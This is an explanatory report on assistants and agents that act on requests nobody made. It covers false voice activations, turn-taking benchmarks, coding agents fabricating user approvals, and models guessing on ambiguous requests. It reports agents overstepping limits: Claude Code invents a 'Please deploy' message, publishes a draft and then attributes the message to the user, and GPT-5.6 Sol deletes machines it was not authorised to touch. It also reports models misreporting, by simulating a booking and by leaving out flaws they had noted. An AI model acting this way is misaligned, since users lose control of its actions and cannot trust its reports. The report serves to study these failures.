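| Lower threshold: catches 99%, wrongly activates in 5% | 19.8 | 47 | 70% |
| Higher threshold: catches 80%, wrongly activates in 0.1% | 16 | 0.9 | 6% |
| A second check rejects half of the false requests | 19 | 4.7 | 20% |
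| The household makes only two requests a day | 1.9 | 9.6 | 83% |

Lowering the threshold catches less than one additional real request a day and adds about 38 false ones. Raising it removes nearly all the false requests, but people have to repeat themselves four times a day. The last row uses the original detector with a family that rarely uses the device. Most activations in that home are mistakes, so two families with identical devices can have very different experiences.

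### A conversation taken for a chain of commands

A false activation usually ends when the device finds no command it can carry out. But in May 2018, the Seattle television station KIRO 7 reported that an Echo in Portland, Oregon, had recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees.

Amazon explained the incident as a series of misinterpretations. A word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa" and woke the Echo. The device interpreted the talk that followed as a request to send a message and asked, "To whom?" It matched more background talk to a name in the contact list, asked the couple to confirm it, and took something else they said for "right". The wife said she had not heard the device ask for permission.

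Each question narrowed the range of replies the smart speaker expected. After "To whom?", it needed a name from a short list, and after the confirmation question, only a yes or a no. Asking for confirmation is normally a good safeguard, but it fails if the device accepts the same background conversation as the answer.

Amazon called this string of events unlikely, which is probably true for any single device. But by 2019 Amazon had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa. If such a string of events had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening on a given device each day, it would happen about once every ten days across 100 million devices.

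Accidental recordings have also led to legal settlements. Reuters reported in January 2025 that Apple had agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action over private conversations that Siri recorded after unintended activations. In January 2026, it reported that Google had agreed to pay $68 million to settle similar claims about Google Assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing. The settlements did not establish how often the devices activated by mistake.

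### Was the speech meant for the device?

Repeating the wake word before every command is tedious, so some assistants keep listening after they answer. They then need to work out whether the next remark is a follow-up addressed to them or part of another conversation. Researchers call this task device-directed speech detection (*A Multimodal Approach to Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Language Models*, 2024).

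Neither the words nor the sound alone is enough to tell whether someone is speaking to a device. "Order a pizza" looks like a command even when an actor on television says it. The sound might reveal that the voice came from a loudspeaker, but a user can say "turn it down" in the same voice to a child or a device. The study therefore fine-tuned a language model to decide from the transcript, features of the sound and signals from the speech recogniser, such as its confidence.

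It measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses requests and accepts other speech equally often. The combined system lowered this rate by up to 39% compared with a text-only model and by up to 61% compared with an audio-only one. These are relative reductions, so a 39% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 6.1%.

An earlier study at Apple, *Multimodal Data and Resource Efficient Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Foundation Models* (2023), compared sound features from a large general-purpose model with features from a small encoder trained on relevant audio. The small encoder's features led to lower error rates, which is useful for phones and speakers because they have limited computing power.

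A home device shouldn't operate at the equal error rate, however, because requests are so rare. At an equal error rate of 5%, the device in the household above would accept 19 real requests and 47 false ones. *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models* (2024) uses a more practical measure, counting false alarms when 10% of follow-up requests are missed. Giving the language model the user's first request, along with information about the recogniser's uncertainty, cut false alarms by 20–40% compared with judging the follow-up alone. The first request helps because "and tomorrow?" makes sense after a question about the weather but is unclear by itself.

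These studies tested dedicated detectors. Newer voice models often make the decision themselves. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three such models did this in simulated customer-service calls. The simulated callers sometimes coughed, spoke to someone else or said "mm-hmm" while the agent was talking. *τ-Voice* counted it as an error if the agent stopped speaking within one second of such a sound or started speaking within two seconds.

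| Result in realistic calls | OpenAI gpt-realtime-1.5 | Google Gemini Live 2.5 Flash | xAI Grok voice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coughs, sneezes and sniffles ignored | 5% | 34% | 58% |
| Speech to someone else ignored | 10% | 45% | 21% |
| "Mm-hmm" and similar sounds ignored | 2% | 85% | 93% |
| User's turns answered | 100% | 81% | 91% |

OpenAI's model answered every turn but also reacted to almost every cough. Google's reacted to fewer coughs but left about a fifth of the user's turns unanswered. This looks like the threshold trade-off again, although Grok ignored more coughs than Google's model and still answered more turns, so the models also differ in how well they tell coughs from speech.

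Not every error in this test is an invented request. Stopping briefly for a cough counts as an error, but the model hasn't attributed any request to the user. Some of the asides were also ambiguous. In one call, the user said "Give me a moment" to someone else and the agent replied "Sure, take your time". A human agent could easily have made the same mistake.

The errors may still affect the task. In calls about retail orders, adding coughs, asides, interruptions and "mm-hmm" to otherwise clean audio lowered the completion rate from 71% to 57% for OpenAI's model and from 45% to 33% for Google's, while Grok's rose from 48% to 52%. Ray and colleagues added these behaviours all at once, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from coughs and asides.

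Dong and colleagues tested newer models and found them far better at ignoring irrelevant speech. Their clips contain such speech in the middle of a user's turn, such as "Nadia, could you hold my water bottle?" during a question about a sofa. They checked whether each model stayed silent during the remark and, only when it did, whether it left the remark out of its answer, so the last column below multiplies the two rates to estimate how often each model did both.

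| Model | Stayed silent | Then left the remark out | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice | 98.5% | 75.4% | 74% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 93.5% | 73.8% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 79.0% | 81.3% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 68.5% | 79.9% | 55% |

The improvement since Ray and colleagues' test is probably smaller than it appears. In these clips the user is still talking, so a model that waits for the end of the turn stays silent whether or not it recognises the remark as irrelevant. The second step is a better test of whether it does, and all four models failed it about a fifth to a quarter of the time by using a remark meant for Nadia in their reply to the user.

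### Has the speaker finished?

A device that answers too early may act on half a request. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, the user begins by asking for a flight to Sydney next weekend, then adds, "but actually, let's sort out the hotel first". If the user pauses before "but actually", the assistant could hear every word correctly and still start booking a flight that the user was about to put off.

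The usual method is to time the silence after speech. Google sets this wait to about 800 milliseconds by default and recommends 500 to 800. With a wait of 100 to 200 milliseconds, the server splits a sentence at natural pauses and sends the fragments to the model without their context. With 2,000 milliseconds or more, every reply feels slow. Google warns about the fragments in its guide, but the sample configuration there sets the wait to 100 milliseconds, so a developer who copies it will get them.

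No single waiting time suits everyone. Dong and colleagues collected pauses of 0.2 to 1.0 seconds from real conversations in which the speaker then carried on. A 500-millisecond timer would cut speakers off during the longer pauses, and people who struggle to find words, as many with aphasia do, may need even more time. Noise can have the opposite effect, since a background television may keep the detector from registering silence and leave the device listening after the speaker has finished.

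A model can also learn when to reply instead of relying on a timer. *D2* (2026) adapts turn-based voice models into full-duplex ones, which process sound in chunks and can decide after each chunk whether to talk. It tested a version of Qwen3-Omni with different chunk lengths. The pause score measures whether the model avoids talking during a short pause, so a higher score should be better.

| Chunk length | Pause score | Delay before replying |
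|---|---|---|
| 80 ms | 21.3% | 0.52 s |
| 160 ms | 19.0% | 0.54 s |
| 320 ms | 25.5% | 0.71 s |
| 640 ms | 55.1% | 1.01 s |
| 1,040 ms | 61.6% | 1.38 s |

Longer chunks have much the same effect as a longer timer. The model has more evidence before each decision and handles pauses better, but the user waits almost a second longer for a reply. Other factors also matter. A smaller model, LLaMA-Omni 2, scored 74.5% on handling pauses with 100-millisecond chunks and a delay of 0.75 seconds. That score was higher than any version of Qwen3-Omni achieved, and the delay was shorter than in the two versions with the longest chunks, but LLaMA-Omni 2's replies after interruptions were of lower quality.

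The commercial models in Dong and colleagues' test tended to wait. Gemini, GPT-Realtime and Grok stayed silent in at least 98% of cases where the user had not finished their turn, and Qwen did so in 89.3%. But the four models began their replies within the expected time in only 27.5% to 41.3% of cases. Across all the models in the study, replies came at the right time in 60.9% of cases where a delay was acceptable, but in only 8.0% of cases that needed an immediate answer.

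### Models that can choose not to answer

In a turn-based system, the model has to produce output whenever the detector classifies a turn as finished. Some newer designs let the model stay silent, so it can treat the input as containing no request.

Gemini's version is a setting called proactive audio. Google says that with it on, the model "can proactively decide not to respond if the content is not relevant". Developers have to enable it, so an app built on Gemini may not have it. Google's guide doesn't include figures for how often the model correctly stays silent or how many real requests it ignores, and there appears to be no independent comparison with the setting on and off. The Gemini results above come from models older than Gemini 3.8 Live, which Google now recommends, and they don't show what effect the setting has.

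GPT-Live, a full-duplex model that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in July 2026, decides many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). OpenAI says that its earlier voice mode relied on silence to tell when a user had finished, and could mistake a brief pause or background noise for the end of a turn.

Deciding more often also creates more opportunities for error. If a model made ten independent decisions a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of starting an unwanted reply, it would start about 0.6 unwanted replies in a 16-hour day. With a one-in-10,000 chance, it would start about 58. Real decisions aren't independent, because a model that has just judged a sound irrelevant will probably judge the next fraction of a second the same way. But a model that listens all day still needs a very low error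 rate per decision.

OpenAI says GPT-Live is better at focusing on the user's voice when there is traffic or conversation nearby, but its launch announcement gives no figures for this. The company's preference tests covered the overall experience and the flow of conversation. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports that people preferred GPT-Live-1 to the earlier Advanced Voice Mode in 75.7% of OpenAI's comparisons. They could have preferred it for its timing or its voice, so the result is little evidence that it handles background noise better.

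OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), published when the model became available to developers in September, reports that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench, which covers pauses, turn-taking and interruptions. It also reports that the language-learning company Speak saw almost 80% fewer interruptions of its learners than with earlier turn-based systems. Both results suggest that GPT-Live is better at judging when someone has finished speaking, which is a different skill from recognising that nobody is talking to it.

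The most relevant outside test comes from Agora, a company that sells voice technology. It compared GPT-Live with ChatGPT's older voice modes in two situations:

| Test | GPT-Live | Older voice modes |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled by a false interruption | 1 of 60 | 22 of 60 (Advanced Voice Mode) |
| Answered background voices in a noisy room | 4 of 30 ten-second windows | None |

The first result is a large improvement and very unlikely to be due to chance. The second suggests the opposite, because GPT-Live joined in when nobody in the room was addressing ChatGPT. According to Agora, the model detects the speech correctly but misjudges whom it is for.

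Thirty windows are only five minutes of audio, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 31%. If the older modes also had 30 windows, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine. A longer test is needed to show whether GPT-Live is worse in this respect. That test should include rooms where nobody wants anything from the device, because a model that has learned to join a conversation smoothly may also join one that doesn't involve it.

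## What happens when an agent acts on a request nobody made?

A voice model that joins the wrong conversation wastes a few seconds, but an agent with tools that makes a similar mistake can publish an article or delete a file, and the user may find out only afterwards. In the Antigravity report, the silent clip led to plans and task lists, and the user could still step in. The most detailed reports of an agent going further concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In those cases, the invented messages appeared in the middle of ordinary typed conversations, with no silent clip or noisy room involved.

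### An agent that answered for its user

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes asking Claude Code in January 2026 for a local preview of a draft article and a list of its five worst errors. The agent found five real typos. It then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked what had happened, it replied "Ha, no that was your message!" before correcting the errors and publishing again.

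In Dwyer's other example, the agent didn't finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to rerun it for the missing routes. It then answered as Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!", singling out an $875 fare between Amsterdam and Johannesburg, and adding that "I" would check the other routes manually. The invented message cancelled a real request instead of adding a new one.

Neither mistake did lasting harm. But Dwyer had been running coding agents with their permission checks switched off since about June 2025, so the software did not prompt him for approval before the agent deployed the article.

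### How an invented sentence spreads

Coding agents work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a list of items, each with a role that indicates how much weight it should carry. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. The model then either replies or calls a tool. If it calls a tool, the software runs it, adds the call and the result to the list, and sends the whole list back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the user's next turn.

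Because the list only grows, the model reads an invented instruction again at every later step. Dwyer's first example would look roughly like this:

| Item | Text added to the history | Actual source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request to preview the article and list its errors | Dwyer |
| 2 | Preview command and its result | Model and tool |
| 3 | List of five errors | Model |
| 4 | Instruction to leave the errors and deploy | Model |
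| 5 | Deploy command and its result | Model and tool |

If item 4 came from Dwyer, item 5 is the correct response to it. A safeguard that only compared the command with the latest instruction would not detect a problem, so it would also have to check who wrote the instruction.

The evidence that nobody made the request can disappear. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces the history with a summary. The summary could record that the user asked for a deployment and leave out the details that would show they didn't.

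An invented request can also outlast the conversation. In the LessWrong thread *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, one user describes an invented request to change a default setting in CLAUDE.md "going forward". That file holds Claude Code's standing instructions, so if the user hadn't interrupted in time, later sessions would have started with a preference the user had never expressed. Codex also gathers user instructions from several sources and sends them to the model under the user's role, so a saved invented request could carry the same authority as a real one.

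Researchers often test agents by having a second language model play the user, and that model sometimes makes up answers that change what the agent does. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulated users that invented approvals and task details. If the simulated user claimed that information was already available, the agent could skip gathering it. If the simulated user offered to finish the task itself, the agent could stop early, much as Claude Code did with the flights. Giving the simulated user more information about the scenario, and telling it to keep to that information, mostly solved the problem.

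In an example from *Beyond IVR* (2026), a customer-service agent asked a simulated shopper to choose between credit card, PayPal and bank transfer. The shopper's instructions did not include a payment method, so the conversation should have stopped there, but the shopper chose credit card. In these tests the invented text arrived in the user's turn, so the agent had little reason to doubt it. The tests are evidence of how invented text spreads, but they do not explain how Claude Code came to attribute its own words to Dwyer.

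The risk of an invented instruction adds up over a long task, as it does for a device that listens all day. If a model had a 1-in-10,000 chance of inventing an instruction at each step, a 200-step task would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one. A user who reads every reply might notice it straight away, but one who leaves the agent running overnight will not.

### A labelling fault or an invented turn?

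In April, Dwyer (2026) returned to the subject in *Claude mixes up who said what* and blamed the harness, the software that assembles the model's input and runs its tools. In Dwyer's account, the model writes some text for its own use and the harness labels it as the user's. The alternative is that the model itself writes a user's message, as Llama 3 did when researchers left the user's turn open.

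The table shows similar cases that other users have posted, taken from Dwyer's April article, the LessWrong thread and *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a bug report about the rival coding tool Cursor. To "commit" is to save changes to a project's history, and a subagent is a second copy of the agent that works on part of a task.

| Source | What came just before | Invented message | What the agent did |
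|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit user, cited by Dwyer | Not stated | Shut down an H100 server too | Claimed that the user had given the instruction |
| User "nathell", cited by Dwyer | The agent asked whether to commit, then background commands finished | Go ahead and commit | Treated it as approval |
| Commenter in the LessWrong thread | The agent asked whether to commit, then a subagent finished | Commit, and change a default setting | Began work, but the user interrupted |
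| Original post in the LessWrong thread | The agent was checking on a training run at intervals | Monitor the run differently | Made the change |
| Cursor user | The agent offered options A, B and C | "I choose B", in Chinese | Responded as if the user had chosen B |

In three of these five cases, as with Dwyer's flights, the agent had just asked the user to decide something. The usual reply to "Shall I commit this?" is yes, so a model that fills in the user's answer will tend to give itself permission. The pattern may also come partly from what people notice, since, as Dwyer points out, users may spot these messages only when the agent has allowed itself to do something bad.

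There is good evidence that coding tools mislabel messages. Cursor's staff confirmed that their software sometimes added a message telling the model to continue after it had finished its reply. Anthropic has fixed a fault in which Claude Code treated automatic triggers, such as scheduled tasks, as if someone had typed them. In Claude Code's automatic mode, such a trigger could approve an action that was waiting for permission. Even when software works as intended, messages labelled as the user's can contain text that no user typed. For example, Codex uses them to tell the model which folder it is working in.

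But mislabelling does not explain the wording. A scheduled task does not produce the sentence "Please deploy", and a model's private reasoning usually reads like working notes, not a cheerful customer reply. Claude Code does write instructions for its subagents, and something similar could appear if a harness returned one of those instructions to the main conversation under the wrong label. Dwyer suspected that subagents were involved, but it would be odd for an instruction to a subagent to thank it and announce plans to check Skyscanner.

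The LessWrong reports point more directly to the model as the source. In the monitoring case, the agent wrote a label marking the next words as a human's, wrote the message, and then acted on it. Cursor's staff also confirmed that the model in their case repeated role labels from its prompt, which could then look like real user messages. Stopping the model at the end of its turn does not keep it from writing a user's message as ordinary text within that turn.

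Research from 2026 found that language models judge who wrote a text by its style as well as its role marker. "Please deploy" sounds like something a user would write, which may be why Claude Code later insisted that Dwyer had written it. That insistence is therefore weak evidence of a labelling fault, although Dwyer relied on it. In the LessWrong commit case, by contrast, when the user objected, the agent accepted that the message was not theirs and said it would disregard it.

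The two explanations can also work together, which seems the most likely account of the two commit cases. The agent asks a question and waits. When a background task finishes, the harness calls the model again with a notice of the result where the user's answer would normally be. The model then makes up the missing answer and carries on.

Anthropic does not appear to have published an explanation of these reports, but one of its changes to Claude Code fits this account. Notices about background tasks now state that no human input has occurred, which is meant to stop the agent from acting on approvals fabricated in the transcript. According to ActuIA's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic also lets developers insert system messages during a task without using a user's turn, so developers have less reason to put software notices in the user's role. No public figures show whether either change has made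 invented approvals less common.

Missing tool results may have a similar effect. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) describes a bug report in which the agent ran several tools at once and some were cancelled. The model made up the missing output "and even a user instruction". The page, whose author sells a handbook on such failures, repeats users' advice to switch to the older Opus 4.7. That may help with made-up results, but it is unlikely to stop invented messages, since the LessWrong thread reports them with both Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

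Outsiders will struggle to settle the matter from screenshots, because the labels are in the raw input sent to the model. A software fault can also look like a weakness of the model. In a different Claude Code fault, users complained that the model forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. According to Anthropic, the cause was a software bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and it had passed several code reviews and automated tests.

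It is also unclear how far the problem extends beyond Anthropic's models. The Cursor case happened in another company's product, but the model was Claude Opus 4.7. Readers told Dwyer of similar behaviour on ChatGPT's website, often in conversations near the model's context limit. Another user recalled Gemini putting a question "from me" into its own answer and then responding to it. These recollections make it less likely that the fault is unique to Claude Code, but without logs they cannot show that the cause is the same.

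### Real requests with invented targets

An agent can also start from a real instruction and invent part of it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user inside the company who authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3 in the report. The model could not find those names where it looked. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7, stopped their active processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

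Nobody disputes who wrote the instruction here, so a check on the message's author would not have helped. The useful check compares the targets. If A is the set of machines the user authorised and T is the set the agent is about to delete, the software should proceed only if every member of T is also in A:

T ⊆ A

In this case A was {1, 2, 3} and T was {5, 6, 7}, so they had no machine in common. The rule is easy to apply when the user names the machines, but it does not directly cover a request like "delete the machines we no longer need", where the agent has to work out the list and the user has to confirm it.

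OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a tendency to assume that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. Its standard test of destructive actions gave little warning, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored only slightly below GPT-5.5. That test measures whether a model avoids overwriting a user's changes while it works, which is a different skill from stopping when the named target does not exist.

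Other agents have filled gaps in less dramatic ways. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small development dataset. The agent did not check how much data there was and chose a database that cost $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, an agent that could not open a booking site decided it must be in a test and simulated the booking. It was in a test, but a real customer might have travelled to the airport believing they had a ticket.

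Most cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the evaluation group METR, are poor comparisons for an agent acting on a request it invented. METR includes an incident only if the agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, and scores how far the agent knowingly overreached and how much it concealed. An agent that mistakes its own sentence for the user's may be following what it treats as an order. One LessWrong commenter worries that the distinction between mistaken and deliberate overreach could become unclear, because a model that invents permission to skip a test no longer faces a conflict between obeying the user and cheating. None of the reports shows a model inventing messages to avoid that conflict.

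### How often does this happen?

Incident reports show that these failures occur and that some are serious. We cannot calculate the failure rate from them, because we do not know how many tasks went well or how many failures nobody reported.

Al Hasan and Biswas made the largest collection of such reports. They gathered 16,586 issues users had filed about 13 AI coding systems, narrowed them to 789 with the help of three language models, and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. They rated 326 of these (60%) as high or critical in severity. Data loss featured in 170. The 547 failures are 3.3% of the issues, but the issues are complaints and feature requests, so this figure doesn't measure how often coding tasks lead to safety failures.

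The 60% probably overstates how severe a typical failure is, because people are more likely to report a deleted database than a strange sentence. Suppose that agents invent 1,000 requests, of which 50 cause serious harm, and that users report 60% of the serious cases and 2% of the rest:

Serious cases reported = 50 × 0.60 = 30

Other cases reported = 950 × 0.02 = 19

Serious share of reports = 30 / 49 = 61%

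Only 5% of the inventions in this made-up example were serious, yet they accounted for most of the reports. We also can't count how many of the 547 failures involved invented requests, because users often leave their exact prompts out of public reports. Without the prompt, it is hard to tell whether the agent invented an instruction or carried out a real one badly. The same difficulty applies to complaints in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted people's files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that one of those users had let the model run directly on their computer with full access, which helps explain the damage but not what prompted it.

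Counts by company are no more reliable, because they mostly reflect how much each company chose to publish. Of the 44 incidents on METR's list, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post.

OpenAI's system card comes closer to measuring a rate. The company had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue real coding sessions by its staff from the same points, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor rated the behaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3, which covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI says the absolute rates remained low. The simulation was fairly realistic. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, and 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But OpenAI warns that its staff's sessions differ from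 those of its customers, and level 3 includes many behaviours besides acting on invented requests.

A direct count would be simpler. The software detects when someone presses a key or speaks into the microphone, so a company could check whether each instruction its agent attributes to the user matches a real input. Dividing the number of unmatched instructions by the number of sessions would give a rate, as long as the count included user messages that the model wrote inside its own turn. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor could run this check on sessions they are allowed to analyse, but none appears to have published the result.

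## Do assistants ask or guess when a request has several readings?

An agent can also carry out the wrong task when the user's request is real but has more than one reading. The agent must either ask a clarifying question or fill in the missing part itself. In most tests, models fill it in, usually without telling the user.

### Three ways a request can be unclear

In a room with a lamp and a fan, "turn that off" could refer to either one. "Book a table" leaves out details such as the restaurant and the time. Noise can also make it hard to tell "turn the heating on" from "turn the heating off".

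All three, unlike empty input, show that the user wants something. A muted microphone leaves every possible request as likely as it was before. "Turn that off" rules out nearly everything except switching off a device, "book a table" settles the action but not its details, and the garbled command leaves two options. Silence is therefore seldom the right response, and the best one depends on whether the context makes one reading much more likely than the others.

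Context sometimes makes clear which reading the user means. In an example from *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (2026), a user says "Turn on the lamp" in a bedroom with two lamps. If one is already on, the assistant should switch on the other without asking. If both are off, it should ask which one the user means.

A request that is clear to a person from context may still be ambiguous to a model. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on spoken requests in simulated and real rooms. Some requests named the device, while others relied on a pointing gesture, a sound, a direction such as "on my right", or the speaker's identity, as in "my room". The table shows how often people and two of the best models identified the right device.

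| How the user indicated the device | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 97.8% | 95.3% | 93.2% |
| Pointing | 97.3% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Sound | 93.1% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Direction | 93.4% | 87.5% | 85.4% |
| "My room" and similar | 91.7% | 72.4% | 63.0% |

The errors suggest that models fall back on shortcuts. In an error analysis of four older models, about half of the wrong choices for pointing gestures were the device nearest the speaker's hand or body. One model attributed a refrigerator's alarm to a microwave because it assumed that beeps usually come from microwaves. A model that cannot follow a pointing finger has good reason to ask which device the speaker means, even if the gesture would be clear to a person.

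Checking the state of the home can help an assistant work out what a user wants. *SMH-Bench* (2026) includes 150 ambiguous requests, such as "the dining room feels like a steamer". Models either received a summary of the home and answered at once, or looked up rooms and devices step by step. Twelve of the 13 models did better with the lookups, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 61.3% to 91.3%. Since the summary also described the home, the improvement may come as much from working in steps as from extra information.

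### How often do models ask?

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. The models nearly always answered without asking for clarification. Claude models asked most often, but on no more than roughly 5% of the ambiguous questions. Supplying Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less often, although Wikipedia can't show which reading the user intended.

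When Su and Cardie instead asked the models to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly labelled 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. The researchers conclude that models often recognise ambiguity without acting on it. This is only partly convincing, because the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. A model that labelled 65% of both clear and ambiguous questions as ambiguous would not be distinguishing between them. Su and Cardie also instructed the models to answer, which discourages clarifying questions, and the newest model they tested was GPT-4.1.

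Coding agents behave similarly. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the descriptions of 500 real software problems, removing details such as error messages. Another copy of GPT-4o played a user who had the full description. The six agents tested mostly went ahead without asking questions unless the prompt told them to.

When the prompt required agents to ask questions, every agent solved more problems, by up to 74% in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89% of what it achieved with the full description, while Llama 3.1 70B's was only 54%. These gains may be slightly too high because the simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which the full description did not necessarily say. Agents also need to recognize when to ask, but only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were good at distinguishing complete descriptions from incomplete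 ones, with accuracies of 89% and 84%.

A larger test with newer models, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), used 48 multi-step tasks such as setting directory permissions and transcribing audio. Each task had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the rules were ambiguous or missing. The test covered five models and four harnesses, with 20,160 runs in total.

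On the incomplete tasks, agents asked a question in an average of 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses and 26.6% with the fourth. The rate depended more on the harness than on the model. Nobody answered the questions, so the researchers estimated how answers would have changed the results. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they replaced the result with the same system's average on the complete task.

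| Version of the task | Success | Estimated success with questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules ambiguous | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Rules missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The estimates are optimistic because they assume that each answer would restore everything the task had left out. Even so, most of the gains are small, because agents rarely asked. The zero for missing rules also needs careful interpretation. Agents finished the work in 77.5% of those runs but broke rules that nobody had told them, such as a ban on opening certain files. A person might have done the same, since it is hard to ask about a restriction when nothing in the request suggests that one exists.

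*ClarEval* (2026) describes what coding agents do when they should ask for clarification. In single-turn tests, they most often assume a likely meaning without saying so, for example by treating "clean up" as an instruction to delete incomplete data. Some do ask, but only a vague question such as "Can you provide more details?" Others invent a condition the user never stated, such as that the data is already sorted.

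With speech, a system can ask about just the doubtful words. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, built a detector that flags words a speech recogniser would probably get right if the audio were clearer. The system then asks what the speaker said between two words it recognised. This cut the word error rate by up to 24% in relative terms. Asking again cannot help with words that sound alike, because repeating them produces the same ambiguity.

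The detector also misses many errors. At a setting where 70% of its flags were correct, it found 39.4% of the errors in one set of meetings and only 10.0% in one set of dinner-party recordings. Flagging more words would catch more errors but needlessly interrupt people more often.

### Do models point out flawed questions about images?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMPCBench*, tested whether models point out a problem with a question when nobody has asked them to look for one. From existing exam-style questions, mostly in science and mathematics, the team made 3,146 flawed versions. It ran them on 14 models from 2025. Three language models judged the replies, and two of these, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were also among the models tested. The overall score combines how often a model points out the flaw with how well it then handles it:

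score = share of flaws pointed out × average quality of the diagnosis and the remedy

| Type of flaw | What it includes | Average score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear expression | Ambiguous wording, unclear aim | 12.9 |
| Contradiction | Between text and image, between images, within the text | 21.0 |
| Missing information | Image damaged (three degrees), absent or unrelated; instruction absent | 26.4 |
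| Unanswerable question | Unknowable futures, properties of things that do not exist | 65.4 |

On average, the models pointed out 33.2% of the flaws. Ambiguous wording was among the hardest to catch, and the models pointed it out about 16% of the time on average. GPT-5.1 pointed it out in 5.4% of cases and the best model, Qwen3-VL-235B, in 42.5%. A model that silently picked a sensible reading counted as having missed the flaw, so some of these failures might not have bothered a user.

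The questions with no instruction come closest to testing whether a model invents a request, because it receives only an image. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out that something was wrong in 69.7% of these cases, GPT-5.1 in 63.0% and Gemini 3 Pro in 9.3%. When someone sends a photo without comment, describing it is a reasonable guess at what they want, but solving a problem shown in it assumes more.

Models that find more flaws can also object to good questions. Li and colleagues tested seven models on 639 pairs of flawed and sound questions:

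| Model | Flawed questions criticised | Sound questions criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 58.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | 1.3% |

The models also responded to flaws differently. Qwen3-VL-235B usually corrected the question and answered it under a stated assumption, doing so for 37% of all flawed inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often asked for clarification, in 23% of cases. Stating the assumption lets the user object without having to answer a question first.

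For five models, the team could compare the reply with the reasoning before it. On average, the reasoning identified 47% of the flaws and the replies 28%. The replies left out nearly half of the flaws that the models had noted in their reasoning. This is better evidence than Su and Cardie's that models fail to act on what they have recognised, because no prompt had told the models to look for a problem.

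### Why training may favour a guess

Su and Cardie suggest that models answer rather than ask because training rewards answers. Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of replies, and a complete answer looks more helpful than a question. The benefit of a question appears only in later turns, which the rater may never see. Tests that score a single reply also favor answering, as do scoring rules that give no credit for "I don't know".

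Suppose a request has two readings with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1 for the user's lost time.

| What the model does | Average score if only the first reply counts | Average score if the conversation continues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the likelier reading | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Asks, then answers | 0 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

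Asking is better for this user, but training that scores only the first reply would teach the model to guess. This would happen even with 100 equally likely readings, because a guess with a 1% chance of being right would still score higher on average than a question.

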